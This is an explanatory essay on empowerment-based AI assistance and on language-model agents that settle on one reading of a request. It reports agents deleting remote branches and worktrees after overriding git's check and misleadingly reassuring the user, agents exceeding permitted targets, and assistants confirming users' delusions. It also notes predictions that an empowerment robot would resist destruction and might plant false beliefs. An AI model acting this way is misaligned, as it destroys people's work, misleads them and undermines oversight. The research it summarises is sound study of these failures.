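In one test, a door stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch, and the leader wants an apple on the far side. The assistant doesn't know about the apple, but standing on the switch gives the leader more places to go. Across three kinds of environment, assistants trained to increase the leader's choices did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The leader's success depended on the assistant in all three, so the tests don't show how such an assistant would affect someone who could manage alone.

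A person with one excellent option also scores badly on two of these measures. Under the noisily rational model with β at 3, someone choosing between two equally good actions picks each half the time, so their immediate choice is 1 bit. If the assistant makes one action better by 1, they pick it 95 per cent of the time and their immediate choice falls to 0.28 bits. The person is better off, but the assistant's score is lower. If the two actions lead to different rooms, one-step entropic choice falls in the same way. Franzmeyer and colleagues report cases where maximising choice led to poor results. They justify the approach with earlier theoretical work showing that, in certain environments, having more options is useful for most possible goals, but it may still be no use for a particular person's goal.

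### Learning a person's influence from experience

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a way to measure influence in settings too complicated for counting or random simulation. The assistant maximises effective empowerment,

E = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

where the E on the right is an average, aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. I is the mutual information between the two, so gusts of wind don't count as influence. It is "effective" because, like the measure that Yang and colleagues use, it depends on what the person and the assistant actually do.

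The assistant estimates this quantity by contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones:

1. The assistant records situations, the actions both players took, and states that came later.
2. One network, φ, turns a situation and both actions into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for a later state. Training makes the product of the two lists large when the later state really followed and small when it came from some other moment.
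3. A third network, φ′, works like φ but leaves out the person's action.
4. The assistant receives the reward (φ − φ′) · ψ.

Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best behaviour, this reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the person's action changed the probability of the later state. If the action doubled the probability, the reward is log 2, or one bit. If knowing the action doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

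The paper also links effective empowerment to how well people do. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where J is the person's reward averaged over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. The person has to be noisily rational, with β as before. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- **Skill coverage:** the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states, so no state is likelier to be valuable than any other.
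- **Ergodicity:** for some pair of strategies, every state has a positive probability of being reached.

In the proof, a noisily rational person who has little to gain from any action behaves almost at random, so their actions carry little information about their goal. Over a long enough horizon, those actions can't carry more information about the future than about the goal. A person with a lot of influence over the future must therefore also be earning a reasonable reward.

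With β equal to e, an effective empowerment of 0.25 (using natural logarithms) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. Increasing empowerment to 0.36 raises that minimum to 0.6. But if the person's average reward was 0.8 before, it could fall to 0.6 while their empowerment rises, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem also doesn't compare the assistant with no help. Its skill coverage assumption is unrealistic too, since people want to be in the kitchen far more often than at a particular spot in the corridor. The paper notes that other distributions of goals would need a correction favouring likelier states, so the designer would have to know something about people's goals.

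### Results on grids and in a kitchen

On block grids with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the method of Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it earned significantly more reward. It did much worse when the assistant sought influence only at the next step. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks also hurt performance, especially on the harder grids.

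The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fetch ingredients and prepare dishes. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table shows the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
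| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The effective-empowerment assistant scored highest in every layout. In two layouts, the reward-inference assistant, which tried to infer what the person valued from their behaviour, did about as well as an assistant that acted at random. In Cramped Room it did much worse, scoring 30 points less than the random assistant.

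That still doesn't show that reward inference did harm, because a random assistant is not the same as no help. It might bring a useful onion by accident or stand in the way. Even an idle assistant could block a narrow kitchen. To measure harm, the researchers would have needed to run the same simulated cook with an idle assistant or with none. They also tested only one way of inferring rewards, which may have failed for reasons that have little to do with inference in general.

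In one episode in Coordination Ring, the assistant followed the person's lead. It waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another. Filling a second, nearly full pot might have produced a dish sooner, but adding to the person's pot gave the person's own action more effect.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* did not test the method with real people, who might change how they cook once they noticed the assistant copying them. The assistant has to see the person's actions. It also learns by trial and error, so someone has to put up with its mistakes while it trains. If the assistant can restrict what it observes, it might raise its score by doing so, without helping anyone.

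### When people want fewer options

When empowerment was weighted too heavily, the copilot hovered, which kept the lander controllable but prevented it from landing. Zhao, in an online discussion of human empowerment as an aim for AI, argues from this that empowerment is not safe to maximise. With a lower weight, people landed about twice as often as with the ordinary copilot, so a defender can reply that the weight was simply too high. But Du and colleagues found the lower weight by counting successful landings, and they also rewarded the copilot for landing, neither of which a designer can do without knowing the person's goal.

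Many ordinary goals require people to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. An assistant should not try to stop them. Zhao adds the examples of tourists who board a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree.

An assistant that maximises empowerment could leave such people worse off than no help. Suppose someone can visit four rooms freely, but a fifth locks behind them for good. While all five are open, their empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If they enter the fifth room, their empowerment drops to 0 permanently. If the assistant bars that room, their empowerment stays at 2 bits indefinitely. With γ at 0.9, that adds up to 20 bits, compared with 2.3 if the assistant leaves the room open and the person enters at the next step. An assistant that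 expects them to enter will therefore bar the door, keeping them out of a room they could have entered without its help.

One reply is that people who seem to give up influence are often trading one kind for another. The submarine passengers can't go anywhere else for a few hours, but they come back with knowledge and a story to tell. This reply works only if the assistant's measure of influence includes what they gain. An assistant that counts only the places they can reach would keep them on shore. The reply also may not cover someone who wants the fifth room for its own sake, since that person may gain no influence of any kind.

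The answer also depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Zhao notes that a short horizon makes it ignore distant consequences, while a long one could make it stop people from ever spending their money. With a fixed cut-off, the assistant also treats an event just before it quite differently from one just after. Effective empowerment avoids a sharp cut-off by sampling a random number of steps ahead, but someone still has to choose γ, which sets the average distance. A designer could match it to how far ahead the person plans, but the assistant would then have to infer something about their preferences, which this approach was meant to avoid.

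Even when empowerment does no harm, it can be slower than a good guess. On the block grid, it took one or two more steps than goal inference with a short, correct list of possible goals. The disadvantage could be larger when the person needs something specific. For someone who wants tea, an assistant that only keeps options open might unlock the kitchen and clear the counter but never put the kettle on. Du and colleagues accept that empowerment is not the best method when an assistant can infer the goal accurately.

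### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that increases one person's influence may reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues tested this on grids of 25 squares, where an assistant helped a user while a bystander went about their own business. To estimate a person's influence, they simulated each move the person could make, followed by two steps in which everyone moved at random. They then measured how much the person's final position depended on the first move. They added this up over 50 steps and counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total was lower than it was with an assistant that chose its actions uniformly at random.

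The table shows the percentage of layouts in which this happened, with 100 randomly generated layouts in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The range from 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two kinds of assistant. The difference between them was significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues call the second kind "goal inference", but their appendix says it can see the user's goal, so the harm to bystanders in that column may not come from a wrong guess about the user.

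The paper counts any fall in influence, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hindered them would therefore score 50 per cent, which is close to several of the figures. The 96 per cent figure is too high to be explained this way. Where the figure is 27 or 31 per cent, the bystander had at least as much influence in most layouts as with a random assistant.

Maximising the user's empowerment also caused a problem that pursuing the user's goal did not. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. The bystander kept trying and failing to reach the square, which would have been empty without the assistant.

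Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it on 110 new layouts, in 106 of which the user-only version disempowered the bystander. The new reward increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. Someone has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up, and choosing a simple sum settles this by counting one bit of influence equally, whoever has it.

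### A fair objective for several people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to derive a better way of combining people's influence from explicit principles. For each goal g that a person h might have, they define a capability C, which is roughly the probability that the person would reach it, reduced for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C²,

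summed over all their possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2.) Squaring gives more weight to goals a person can reach reliably. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has a power of 1 bit, while someone with an even chance of reaching any of four has a power of 0.

The combined power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

summed over people, where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. If an assistant takes away one person's only bit, no gain for the other, however large, can make up for it. A robot following this rule would have a strong reason not to freeze a bystander to help its user.

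Unlike ordinary empowerment, the measure also allows for people's mistakes. If a person is choosing from a menu and their β is 3, the robot does best to offer about 19 options, because the person would pick the wrong one too often if there were more. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options. In another example, a person gives a wrong order one time in ten and cares little about delay, so the robot asks them to confirm the order once before carrying it out.

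The robot doesn't estimate what anyone wants, but it still needs to predict how people would act for each goal they might have. If its model of their mistakes is wrong, it can therefore misjudge their power, much as an assistant that infers people's goals can misjudge those goals. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot would usually let people pause it but would probably stop them from destroying it, because being destroyed would end its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made their goals easier to reach. These predictions come from small mathematical examples and informal argument. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to later work and call for independent attempts to find failures.

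### Combining empowerment with inference

An assistant could infer the goal when the evidence is good and increase the person's empowerment when it isn't. Du and colleagues suggest such hybrids as future work, and their results on the block grid give a rough idea of when to switch. With the person in the centre, goal inference was about two steps faster than empowerment when its short list of possible goals included the true one, but it failed 45 per cent of the time when the true goal was missing from the list.

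If a failed trial runs to the 1,000-step limit, goal inference is better on average only if the list contains the true goal more than 99.5 per cent of the time. If someone fixes the problem after 20 steps, that threshold falls to about 73 per cent. So the choice depends mostly on how long a mistake lasts.

The assistant could switch to help that doesn't depend on guessing the goal when it sees signs that no listed goal fits, such as the low estimates of β in the experiments by Bobu and colleagues. It could also switch when the person stops making progress, as they do beside a blocked goal. It shouldn't base this decision on its belief in the most likely goal, because that belief can be close to 1 even when the true goal isn't on the list.

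Zhao considers a similar design, with one mode for empowerment, another for inferring and assisting with goals, and a higher-level component that detects when a person means to commit to something. He doubts it would work, because detecting commitment is itself a form of goal inference. The component could miss that someone wants to enter the room that locks behind them, and the assistant would keep them out.

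Heitzig and Potham suggest a gradual mixture instead of two separate modes. The robot would weight each possible goal in their measure by how likely it currently considers that goal. With equal weights, it would only empower people, and as it became surer of one goal, it would act more like an ordinary assistant. Designers could control the balance by setting how quickly the robot learns and forgets.

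They have not tested this mixture, and a simple calculation suggests a problem with it. Suppose that without help a person has a 0.7 chance of reaching whichever of four rooms they want. The robot can make room B certain, but only by closing the other three. Because the measure squares each chance, leaving the rooms alone scores 0.7², or 0.49, while making B certain scores the probability the robot gives to B being the goal. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of B would therefore close the other rooms, and the person's average chance of getting where they want would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. An exponent closer to 1 would raise the threshold for closing rooms from 0.49 towards 0.7, where it should be. The robot would also be more reluctant to close rooms if it expected the person's goal to change, since they might want one of them later.

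## Language-model assistants that settle on one reading of a request

A language-model assistant usually learns what a person wants from a typed request, and it responds with text, code or changes to files. A request is stronger evidence of the person's goal than a few steps towards a door, but people leave things out of their requests. An assistant that guesses the missing details may delete something the person needed.

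### From a vague request to a deleted branch

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user asked a coding agent, a language model that can run commands, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers and remote ones on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

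The request left open which copies of the branches to delete and how old a branch must be to count as "old". To illustrate the first question with invented numbers, suppose that before reading the request, the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting both local and remote branches deleted, and 0.3 to the user wanting only local ones deleted. People with either aim are about equally likely to type these words, so the request barely changes these probabilities. The agent's preference for the first reading comes from its starting assumptions.

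A probability of 0.7 is far too low to justify deleting the remote branches. Suppose the right clean-up is worth 1 to the programmer, no clean-up is worth 0.9 because doing it by hand is a small chore, and deleting a colleague's unfinished work is worth −5. The agent then needs to be more than 5.9/6, or about 98 per cent, sure before it deletes the remote branches. Deleting the old local ones fits both readings, so it could start there and ask about the rest. If it deletes a remote branch that nobody else has a copy of, no later correction will bring the work back.

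Language models can also commit themselves to a reading through their own output, which the robots in earlier sections could not. A model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything already in the conversation, including the model's own words. The model may give weight to two readings of a request, but it can write only one. After it has written "I'll remove the stale remote branches", it may continue as if the user had chosen that reading.

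### Answering before the request is complete

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle this. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

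In one of the problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the assistant has to work out how long he needs to build up a stock of 60. If the user mentions the melting last, an assistant that answers before then will say three hours. But 8 snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, scored on average 95.1 per cent of what they achieved with the original instruction, so the splitting had lost little information. Scores fell by 39 per cent on average when the pieces arrived one at a time, even though models could try several answers and a conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

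The models had not lost much of their ability. Their best attempts at each task, measured by the 90th percentile of ten runs, were only 16 per cent worse. But the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. This pattern would arise if results depended heavily on whether the model's first guess happened to be right. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete answers too early, based on assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. The models also neglected the middle of a conversation and wrote long replies that introduced further assumptions.

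The best evidence that early answers do lasting damage comes from a further test, in which the user repeated every piece of the instruction in one final message. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, averaged 59.1 on four of the tasks when it received the pieces one at a time. It scored 76.6 with the final summary, and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchange must account for most of the 14-point difference. A person who realises that an assistant has misunderstood them may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to keep correcting it.

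The study compares each model's performance with that of the same model given all the information at once, and does not measure how people would have done without its help. It comes close to isolating the effect of premature commitment, but some of the loss comes from the model forgetting what the user said. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Software tasks with missing details

A wrong guess does more harm when the assistant is editing a large program. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 500 real reports of software faults, each with tests that show whether a repair works. They had a language model shorten the reports, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents then attempted the repairs with the full report, with only the short one, or with the short one and a simulated user who knew the full version and could answer questions.

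Asking improved every model's results, by up to 74 per cent over working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at using the answers, reached 89 per cent of the performance it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 per cent. But the models got these results only when they were required to ask. By default, they went ahead without asking, even when a great deal was missing. When asking was optional, most also had trouble telling a complete report from an incomplete one, though Claude Sonnet 4 did so correctly 89 per cent of the time.

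Qwen 3 Coder wasted some of its questions. It would ask which files needed changing, receive the answer, and then search the program for the same files anyway. It solved 52 per cent of problems when it had been told which files to change and 55 per cent when it had not, though the difference may partly reflect which problems prompted it to ask.

Newer models still struggle when a request is incomplete. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelancing website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it started writing the software. Another model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The best of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test in only 67 per cent of the tasks. Anthropic's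 Claude Opus 5 did so in 63 per cent.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of the questions on two of the lower-scoring models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| What the model had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6 | 5 |
| Incomplete request and answers to its questions | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements | 75 | 71 |

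Asking questions greatly improved GPT-5.6 Luna's result, but it still scored 26 points lower than when it had the complete requirements. It could have closed that gap by asking better questions or by understanding the answers better. It failed 25 per cent of the tasks even with complete requirements, so those failures were not caused by wrong guesses about what the client wanted.

Most of these studies measure whether an agent lacks information, not whether it misreads the information it has. An agent that doesn't know what the client wants may still guess correctly, as Qwen 3 Coder sometimes did. Li and colleagues come closer to measuring misreading. After the questioning ended, they had a separate copy of each agent answer 512 questions about what the client wanted. Of the requirements that the original request had omitted but the client had fully explained, agents still got 2.8 to 6.4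 per cent wrong, depending on the model.

A task has about five requirements. If an agent misunderstood each one with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others, it would misunderstand at least one in about 23 per cent of tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to carry through to the code, which passed the matching tests 86 to 91 per cent of the time when the agent had explained the requirement correctly and 34 to 68 per cent of the time when it had explained it wrongly.

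Neither of these studies compares outcomes with and without help. A client who receives software that fails its tests has lost time and perhaps money, but in a new project the agent has little to destroy. The risk is greater when the agent works on files that already contain someone's work.

### When an agent destroys someone's work

In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer describes such a loss. A worktree is a folder that holds a working copy of a project, so that a programmer can have several branches open at once. During a conversation about removing old worktrees, the developer told the agent to go ahead. They meant that it should work out which folders were out of date and perhaps show them a list, but the agent deleted every folder.

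Git, the program that manages these folders, normally refuses to delete a worktree that contains unsaved changes. The agent had to override that check for the first folder, but it then used the same override for all the others. Without the override, its misreading would have removed only folders with nothing unsaved in them, but instead it permanently deleted half-finished features. The agent then reassured the developer that the branches still existed. This was true but didn't help, because the lost work had never been saved to a branch.

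This developer was clearly worse off than with no help, since the work would have survived if the agent had done nothing. But this is one person's account, so it is not evidence of how often such losses happen.

Anthropic's log contains a similar near miss. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It was guessing which job the user meant, and the one it chose could have belonged to someone else.

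Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of harmful action that don't involve an attacker or an agent with aims of its own. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as its own. In practice, misreading a request is hard to distinguish from exceeding it. For example, Anthropic attributes the deleted remote branches to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness.

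### What developers have measured

The companies that build these agents published several measurements in 2026, but most of the measurements combine misread requests with other kinds of failure. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by doing things the user hadn't asked for, although this remained rare. Another OpenAI test, described in the GPT-5.5 system card, is closer to the Mergify case. It measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidentally destroying data. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, read the newer model's results on avoiding such accidents as a step backwards.

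According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation of Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had received. Astra was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in tests that imitated office work. Such actions include losing data, but also making unauthorised payments and getting around security controls, which an agent can do even when it understands the request.

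In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions in the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. The test measures whether a model stays within its limits, so a model could score perfectly and still delete the wrong branches inside them.

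Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command, or it can run in "auto mode", where a separate model blocks commands that look dangerous or that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared the two approaches in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

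These percentages come from flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic was using the comparison to support a product decision, and a language model did the grading.

The same article suggests that approval is weak evidence of what users want. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, and 86 per cent of the testers approved it. These figures come from different groups, but if both are taken at face value, an approval raises the odds that a command is acceptable by a factor of only 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. An agent that treats approval as confirmation that it understood the request makes the same mistake as the robot that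 took a lack of resistance for agreement.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent shows them a whole plan, since they reject 39 per cent of such plans. A plan for the branch clean-up would have shown the word "remote" before anything was deleted.

A second model that checks an agent's actions can also misread a request. An earlier version of auto mode let through 17 per cent of the actions when Anthropic tested it on 52 real ones that had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

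These figures compare one model with its predecessor or one form of supervision with another. None compares people who used an agent with people who worked alone.

### Training an assistant to stop at a decision

A coding assistant that makes suggestions while someone types can do harm on a smaller scale. If it proposes a long block of code that rests partly on a wrong assumption and the programmer accepts it, the programmer then has to find and fix the faulty part. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained assistants to stop writing before they reach such an assumption. Their method, Empower, uses effective empowerment, a measure of how much a person's own actions affect what happens later.

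To create each training example, they took a finished program and cut it off at a random point. A language model then estimated how predictable the rest was, seeing only the code before the cut and not the problem that the program was meant to solve. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold,

P(continuation | code so far) > 2^(−η),

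and then stop. The researchers choose η, and a higher value allows longer suggestions.

Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.36. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.8, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth, where the program could go in several directions, to the programmer.

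Ellis and colleagues justify this by showing that a person's influence through the next piece of text can't exceed the uncertainty about what that piece will be. If the next word is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer hardly any influence, so the assistant may as well type it. But text that is hard to predict doesn't always give the programmer much influence. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant would still stop and wait for the programmer to type it.

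They first tested the method, Empower, on 554 competition problems, with another language model playing the programmer. The comparison assistants included untrained models, untrained models limited to 10 or 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and models trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With a small Llama model as the assistant, Empower's success rate was more than twice that of the best alternative.

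One of their measures also counts the effort of using the assistant. A correct program scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

and an incorrect one scores 0. Someone who solves a problem after reading 3,000 tokens of suggestions and writing 200 tokens themselves scores 0.67. If they could have solved it alone by writing 600, they would have scored 0.74. The formula could therefore detect an assistant whose suggestions take more effort to read than they save. Empower had the highest scores, but Ellis and colleagues don't report a score for the simulated programmer working alone.

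Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. One used Empower and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Fourteen of the 18 expected to enjoy using the Empower assistant more, a statistically significant majority. Eleven thought its suggestions were more relevant, a majority that could easily be due to chance.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
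|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These averages imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and ignored or rejected about 190. With the other assistant, they accepted about 21 and ignored or rejected about 310. Most of Empower's benefit may therefore have come from interrupting people less. People also deleted less of the code they accepted from Empower, which fits the idea that it made fewer wrong assumptions, though people delete code for other reasons too.

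The assistant in this study used η = 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. In the example above, it would have learned to write the fourth piece too. Ellis and colleagues chose this setting after a pilot study, so people seem to have preferred an assistant that was more willing to guess than the one in the simulations.

The participants had spent 25 minutes on the problem without an assistant before trying either one, but the researchers don't compare that period with the assisted ones. The study therefore shows that people preferred an assistant that stopped sooner, but not whether either assistant was better than none. All the tasks were competition problems, where a bad suggestion is easy to delete.

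### Disempowerment in real conversations

An assistant can also disempower someone by giving them exactly what they ask for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The measures in earlier sections instead count how many outcomes a person can bring about. Under the paper's definition, someone could have every option available and still be disempowered, because the assistant has misled them about what each option would lead to.

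The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user hands it a series of personal decisions.

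About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The other two kinds were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

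Most of this has little to do with guessing a goal wrongly. In one pattern, users came to believe that colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them and asked for confirmation. The assistant understood what they wanted to hear and gave it to them. The two problems can overlap, however. In the paper's example, a person asks an assistant to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest. If the assistant misjudges their position and they submit the comment anyway, their action does not express their values.

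About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Assistants could misread programmers often without raising the software figure, because a mistake such as deleting the wrong branch doesn't usually distort anyone's beliefs or values, and the first filter removed purely technical conversations.

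The study also has no comparison group of people who didn't use an assistant. Without one, someone with a false belief might have found support for it elsewhere, or a friend might have talked them out of it.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. An assistant that learns from such ratings may become better at predicting what people will approve of, but the ratings would not show that some users later wished they had trusted their own judgement.
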